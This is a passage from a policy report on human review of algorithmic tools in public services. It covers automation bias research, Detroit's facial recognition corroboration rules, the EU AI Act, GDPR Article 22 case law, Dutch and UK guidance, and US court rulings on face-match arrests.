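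The answers may still become routine, since officials can paste in standard phrases or ask a chatbot to write them. Allegheny's hotline staff stopped giving feedback partly because managers rarely replied. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats for three months. The tutors found the work repetitive and, like the hotline staff, were frustrated by the lack of response. They remained unsure whether their comments mattered even after the researchers redesigned the screen. Their work was much less consequential than a benefits decision, and the study did not measure how many errors they missed. But an agency that collects reasons should at least tell staff what it did with them.

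### Accountability and time

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on simulated flights and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but that may be because they were more conscientious.

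Kupfer and colleagues also found that people checked job candidates more thoroughly when told about errors the system might make, but not when their responsibility was stressed. A specific warning beside the output may therefore work better than a reminder of responsibility.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* is more encouraging. In a simulated combat task, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. This one small experiment doesn't outweigh the other two.

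The decisions managers review may affect automation bias more than what they say about responsibility. If managers discuss only overrides, as Allegheny's staff believed theirs did, officials are held to account only when they disagree with the tool. Managers could instead review equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs and ask only whether each decision was right. They would need cases where the right answer is known, such as test cases planted among real ones.

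Extra time also seems to help, though it may not be enough. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 40 people made judgements with an AI's suggestions. The suggestions influenced people more when they had less time to decide after seeing them, and people trusted themselves more when they had longer to study the problem beforehand. These effects were weaker for spatial puzzles, which involve more reasoning. However, the pathologists Rosbach and colleagues studied deferred to AI no more often under time pressure.

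An agency should set aside staff time for checking before it switches a tool on. If staff don't have time to check every flag properly, the agency can raise the cut-off so that the tool flags fewer cases. The tool will then miss some real problems, but staff will have time to check the flags they get.

### Detroit's corroboration rule

In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition search. The city did not admit liability, but it agreed to the rules attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The rules require independent evidence before a line-up as well as before an arrest.

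| Stage | What police must do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Use a still image, and have reasonable suspicion that the search will help to investigate a violent crime or serious home invasion | Search live or recorded video, or use an unsuitable image |
| Lead | Have two examiners and a supervisor sign it | Treat it as a positive identification |
| Photo line-up | Have a supervisor confirm that independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is then shows the photos one at a time | Include an image that came from the face search, tell the witness about the search, or show the photos to someone who did not see the culprit in person |
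| Arrest or warrant | Have further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders, and attach the lead report to any warrant request | Rely on the lead and a line-up identification alone |

The requirement before a line-up matters because of the look-alike problem. In the earlier invented example, a witness's identification raised the chance that the suspect was guilty only from 50% to about 55%. If police first drop the leads that other evidence contradicts, so that 90% of the remaining suspects are guilty, the same identification raises that chance from 90% to about 92%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the other evidence.

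The lead report also gives the prosecutor and judge information that a detective's summary can omit. It must include the original image and any altered version, and list features such as poor light that make the result less reliable. It must state that any result will be wrong if the culprit's photo isn't in the database. It must give the number and dates of other photos of the same person in the database, so a defence lawyer could ask whether the search returned those too.

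The rules would have prohibited the searches in some well-known cases, including the bank fraud case involving Angela Lipps and the car theft for which Jacksonville deputies arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, after a false match. Richardson says that nobody contacted him first or checked whether he had been in Florida. According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, the sheriff's office that maintains the database says that "independent investigation is required". Detroit also requires named people to approve each step and treats any violation as major misconduct punishable by dismissal. A federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

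One weakness of the rule is that it lets the second examiner know the first one's choice. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the police said they had already introduced three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest. But three sign-offs add little if all three people are judging the same resemblance.

The rule can also keep police from solving a crime. If a robbery leaves them with only a still image and a witness who saw a stranger, they may find a likely name and have no way to proceed. Detroit in effect accepts that some guilty people will escape so that fewer innocent people are jailed.

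It is hard to tell whether the rule works. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the policies "best-in-the-nation", but the ACLU helped to represent Williams and was judging the text of the policies, not their results. The police must report weekly how many searches they ran and how many leads these produced, but not how many leads proved wrong. The settlement also ordered an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023, which can reveal past mistakes but not the effect of the new rule.

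### A benefits interview after a high-risk flag

Several of these measures can fit into one interview. In this invented case, Dana claims housing benefit and writes on her form that she stopped working at a care home on April 30. The tool has flagged her claim because payroll data include a £410 payment from the care home on May 28.

If the office interviewed only flagged claimants, Dana's caseworker, Omar, would guess that she had been flagged, so it also interviews some unflagged claimants chosen at random. He reads Dana's file with any flag hidden. He records that nothing suggests undeclared work, but that he can't tell how she has paid her rent since May. Reading the whole file may help him find problems that the tool missed. Romeo and Conti report that people find these harder to notice than false alarms.

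Omar begins with an open question, "How have you been managing since the spring?", and avoids asking "Are you still working at the care home?" Dana says she left in April and has been borrowing money from her sister. He writes this down before opening the flag.

The flag conflicts with his first view, so he has to seriously consider that he may be wrong. He tells Dana that software compared her claim with payroll records, shows her the £410 entry and asks what it was for. She says it was holiday pay that the care home owed her. He gives her a week to send the payslip, and her benefit continues in the meantime.

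If the payslip confirms Dana's account, Omar clears her of undeclared work and checks separately whether the benefit rules count holiday pay as income. If it shows wages for shifts in May, the flag was right. In both cases he records his first view, the reason for the flag, Dana's answer and the payslip that settled the matter.

If the care home has closed and Dana can't get a payslip, Omar refers the case to a supervisor. She reads the documents and Dana's account before she sees the flag or Omar's opinion.

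| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Read the file and record a view first | Experiments, though mostly not with caseworkers |
| Ask open questions before mentioning the payment | Judgement, since a leading question can suggest an answer |
| Compare the flag with the first view | Experiments show that people can cling to a first answer, but the remedy is judgement |
| Show Dana the evidence and say that a tool was used | Judgement, supported by cases such as Angela Lipps's, in which bank records showed that the match was wrong |
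| Keep paying while she finds the payslip | Judgement, informed by the harm to Dutch families whose payments stopped |
| Record reasons whatever the decision | Interviews in Allegheny County, which showed the effect of asking only for reasons to reject |
| Refer doubtful cases to someone who hasn't seen the first opinion | Indirect evidence from the face-label experiment |

Referring a case to a supervisor is perhaps the least understood step. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, a position paper, points out that most thinking about human oversight assumes a single decision-maker, although hierarchical teams often make the decisions in public services. If a supervisor always backed the tool, Omar would soon learn not to refer anything.

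Omar tells Dana about the software, while Detroit's officers are not allowed to tell a witness about a face search. This difference makes sense because police need the witness's memory to be independent of the software, and knowing about the search could make the evidence less reliable. Dana needs to know because the decision affects her and she can't correct a payroll entry she doesn't know about.

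## What does the law require of human review?

In most places, the law requires that officials who review a tool's output can understand it and are free to reject it. It rarely requires an agency to show that its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, but its duties for frontline tools do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the main European rule is an older one on automated decisions, which can cover a decision an official signed if the tool's score effectively settled it. In the United States, the rules come mostly from states and courts. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue the detective who arrested him after a facial recognition match.

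### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing, migration, asylum and border control, and software that helps decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 sets duties for providers, the organisations that develop a system. They must design it so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
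- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires deployers, the agencies that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 also requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An agency may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum uses if they consider the check disproportionate, and these uses cover most of the officials who use face searches. Losing the check may matter less than it seems, since a second person who compares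 the same two faces adds little.

A less noticed rule in Article 26 may protect suspects better. It bars police from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from a retrospective face search. But it does not specify what other evidence they need, so a detective could argue that a witness's choice from a line-up is enough, even if the witness picked a look-alike whom the software had found.

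These duties will not apply to some tools. Software that only applies rules written by people, as Avola does, may not count as AI under the Act. A provider can also decide for itself that a tool on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because the tool only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that officials may defer to such a tool anyway. If the provider has classified it as low-risk, Article 14 does not apply, so nobody has to warn officials about automation bias.

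### New dates and a weaker training duty

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Those uses include law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

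Tools that public bodies already use may have even longer to comply. The duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights will apply to existing systems from 2030, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study from before the amendments.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Since February 2025, organisations had been required to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the law firm Abreu Advogados, organisations must still promote adequate knowledge but no longer have to ensure a specific level. An agency could probably meet this duty with a general online course. The evidence for such courses is weak, and even doctors with 20 hours of AI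 training did much worse when a chatbot misled them.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, although reviewers may also be prone to confirmation bias or algorithm aversion, and the drafting history does not explain the choice.

Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation. The provider has to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the agency controls their workload, training and working conditions, which also cause this bias. If a provider adds a warning to the log-in screen and the agency then gives its caseworkers two minutes per claim, the provider may have met its legal duty, but the caseworkers are still likely to approve claims without reading them.

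Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the two articles together, so that an agency would also have to make its reviewers aware of the bias to the extent that it controls the causes. They argue that a warning should count only if it works, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. No court has yet had to rule on either reading.

A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision does not show that an official deferred to the tool. Evidence of bias usually has to come from many decisions, and re-creating an agency's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions.

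The experts would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring. A provider states that its system will invite women to interview at a rate at least 80% of that for men. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, which is 75%. The overseer can reasonably decide that the process was fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If the overseer accepts the list, it is hard to tell whether they used good judgement or simply deferred to the system.

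Seeded test cases would avoid much of this difficulty, but Article 14 does not explicitly require them. Laux and Ruschemeier think that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will impose the cost. They would accept technical standards that refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified.

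They also warn that providers might protect themselves by encouraging reviewers to doubt the tool too much. The agency would then bear the consequences of the extra mistakes, as would the people whose correct approvals reviewers had overturned.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police.

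An agency can avoid the ban by having a person make the decision, but that person's involvement must be real. The EU's data protection regulators state in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

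Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an agency could meet all its duties under the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. The Act deals with how people design the system and organise its oversight, while the Court looked at how the whole decision came about.

The Court did not set an acceptance rate above which a score counts as the decision. An agency whose staff nearly always accept the score would be safer if it could show what they examined before agreeing.

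The ruling concerned a company and a bank. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applied it to government in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The junior finance minister had asked whether the tax administration needed a new law to let software select tax returns for manual checks. The authority's answer has several steps:

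1. The software's choice to select a return is a "decision" based on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict something about a person. If it labels 1% of returns risky, it has profiled the other 99% too, as low-risk.
2. An ordinary check does not usually affect someone enough to trigger Article 22, even though it makes an error in the return more likely to come to light.
3. The effect can become significant if selection raises the chance of serious consequences, keeps happening to the same person or affects them for a long time.
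4. Consequences must therefore wait until an official has reviewed the case. If the software alone produces them, a specific law has to allow it.

This reasoning distinguishes between two offices that use the same flag. In one, a caseworker reads the flagged file before anything happens to the claimant. The other stops the benefit as soon as the flag appears and reads the file later, so the family loses its income before anyone has looked at the case. The authority also warns against automatically storing a risk result or sharing it for other purposes, because a wrong label could then follow someone from one office to the next.

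In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sent the ministry a letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), urging the tax administration to plan a check of its selection tools against Article 22. The authority had not investigated what the tax administration was doing.

These rules may change. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but the changes were still under negotiation when the Omnibus became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

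### Reviewing every passenger hit

EU countries collect airline passengers' booking details and automatically compare them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court of Justice ruled on the limits of this system and described the human review of matches. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were wrong matches.

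The Court held that staff must review each hit individually before the authorities act on it. Countries must give reviewers clear and precise rules so that they apply the same objective standards in every case, and reviewers must document their work. If a reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that reviewers might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the review pointless and leave the passenger without a proper way to challenge the result. Reviewers of Dutch childcare benefits also could not find out why their system had flagged someone.

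The ruling interprets a directive on passenger data, so it does not automatically bind a welfare office. It is still a more precise model than Article 14, because it covers the order of events, the standards for the review and what happens when the reviewer disagrees.

### What regulators count as meaningful

*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published for consultation in March 2025, turns the general requirement into questions for the people who design a review process. The table groups some of these questions under four things a reviewer needs and includes examples of failure from the draft.

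| The reviewer needs | Questions to ask | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Could the reviewer decide without the algorithm? Do they know which factors it uses? | A reviewer who doesn't understand the tool has to redo the whole assessment to weigh its result |
| Information | Can the reviewer see or obtain more than the tool used? | The tool draws a wrong conclusion from an empty address field, when the address is secret for the person's protection |
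| Time | How many cases does each reviewer handle, and is there a daily minimum? | Social media moderators get a few seconds for each post |
| Authority | Can the reviewer overrule the tool in practice as well as on paper? | A manager sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct it |

The draft also recommends that reviewers regularly decide some cases without the tool and see some randomly selected people among those it has flagged. It warns that staff may hesitate to overrule the tool if managers punish mistakes harshly. Allegheny's call workers described much the same fear.

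The authority published its final guidance in July. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), stresses that review must not be merely symbolic and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The final guidance recommends tracking figures such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Such figures alone would not distinguish Office A from Office B in the earlier example.

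The European Data Protection Supervisor sets a higher standard, although its paper does not claim to interpret the law. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. To show that it meets these definitions, an agency would need evidence that decisions are better with the reviewer than without one, not just a description of its procedure.

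The EDPS gives an example of reviewers without authority. In 2020, the exams regulator in England used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised the regulator but had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### What Dutch agencies do in practice

Drouen and colleagues asked Dutch public bodies how their practice compared with the authority's advice. They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations and received 36 complete replies, then held group discussions with 11. The findings are only indicative because there were so few replies, and the researchers did not observe staff at work.

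Nearly all the organisations took human review for granted. Many thought that a tool's selection had little influence on the final decision, because an inspector might still read the file and visit the person before imposing a fine. That may be true for a long investigation, but the experiment with "same person" labels suggests that knowing why a case was selected may affect how people judge it.

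Staff could not always see how the tool had made its selection. Some organisations withheld this information so that staff would judge the case without prejudice. One hid both the score and whether the person had been selected by the tool or at random. Withholding such information seems to conflict with the Dutch authority's advice that officials must understand how the process works and how it shapes the decision.

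An agency can probably teach staff in general terms which records the tool uses and when it tends to be wrong, and still hide its result in a particular case until they have recorded their own view.

Two organisations had tried to make review more substantial. One had let staff choose what to do after a selection, instead of following a fixed series of steps. The other had begun to hire more highly educated decision-makers, hoping they would judge more critically.

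### Britain's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 after Brexit but has now replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts the general ban on significant decisions that software makes alone, although strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must instead tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

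The Act also defines a solely automated decision more directly than the GDPR does, as one taken with no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. For now, much of the detail comes from the regulator's guidance, including its example of the hiring manager who rejects a candidate with a click.

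If a Home Office official took two seconds to accept a recommendation from the IPIC tool, a lawyer could argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful and that the safeguards therefore applied. But the lawyer would first have to show that the recommendation led to a significant decision, which the Home Office would dispute. The lawyer would also have no recorded reasons to examine.

The police have similar rules, but they may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

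### The Kentucky ruling

In 2024, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Osorio says the detective relied solely on a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

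The detective, Ryan Kilmer, asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Chad Meredith refused in November 2026. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also declined, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

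This is an early ruling, not a verdict, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Other federal judges can disagree, since a trial court's ruling does not bind them. Even so, the ruling may help Angela Lipps, who makes similar allegations against the city of Fargo and its detective.

The judge's second point may matter more in practice. He saw "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Part of the fault would then be what the detective left out, much as in Kimberlee Williams's case in Maryland.

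The ruling does not settle how much corroboration is enough, or whether a line-up built around the match would count. According to the complaint, Florence's policy, like the rules in many other places, already treated a match only as a lead.

### State rules on face matches

Some states have written corroboration rules into law, as Detroit did in its settlement. They take different approaches:

| State | Rule |
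|---|---|
| Washington (2020) | Police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Decisions with legal effects need review by trained people who have the authority to change them |
| Virginia (2022) | Police may not use a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause, but a defendant may use one to show innocence |
| Maryland (2024) | A match may not be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. Police need additional evidence that they obtained independently |

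Virginia's rule applies the removal test strictly, because the other evidence must justify the warrant. But it could also keep the judge from learning where a tainted line-up came from. Maryland's requirement for independent evidence addresses that problem more directly, provided the application discloses the search. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

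California's law on AI-drafted police reports takes another approach and requires disclosure.

### Being told, being heard and appealing

People can usually appeal against a refused benefit or visa on ordinary grounds without knowing that software was involved. But someone unaware of the software may not know which mistake to look for, as in Dana's case.

The strongest GDPR rights, in Article 22, apply only when no person takes a real part in the decision. This gives agencies a reason to describe even a brief check as meaningful. When software alone makes a decision under a contract or with someone's consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. A law that authorises such a decision must provide suitable safeguards. The Dutch authority thinks general administrative law can often provide these if officials apply it properly, though vulnerable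 people may need extra help to reach the agency.

The AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 26 requires agencies to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them, though different rules apply to the police. Article 86 gives a person harmed by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even if an official made the final choice. National or EU law can restrict it, so a suspect in a police investigation may not get an explanation until much later.

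Whether a person is heard also depends on the reviewer. The Dutch authority's draft says that reviewers may need to contact the person about an unusual or missing entry, but that asking can be a burden. Training could cover when contact is justified and what else might answer the question.

Few of the organisations that Drouen and colleagues interviewed told people directly that a tool had selected them. Some mentioned algorithms in a privacy statement or the public register, though several doubted that citizens read these. Others feared that telling people would increase distrust, or that people who knew the selection criteria would evade checks. Evasion is a reasonable concern for a fraud tool, but an office can withhold its criteria and still tell a claimant that software selected the file and which record prompted the check. Only a few organisations recalled the use of algorithms coming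 up in an appeal.
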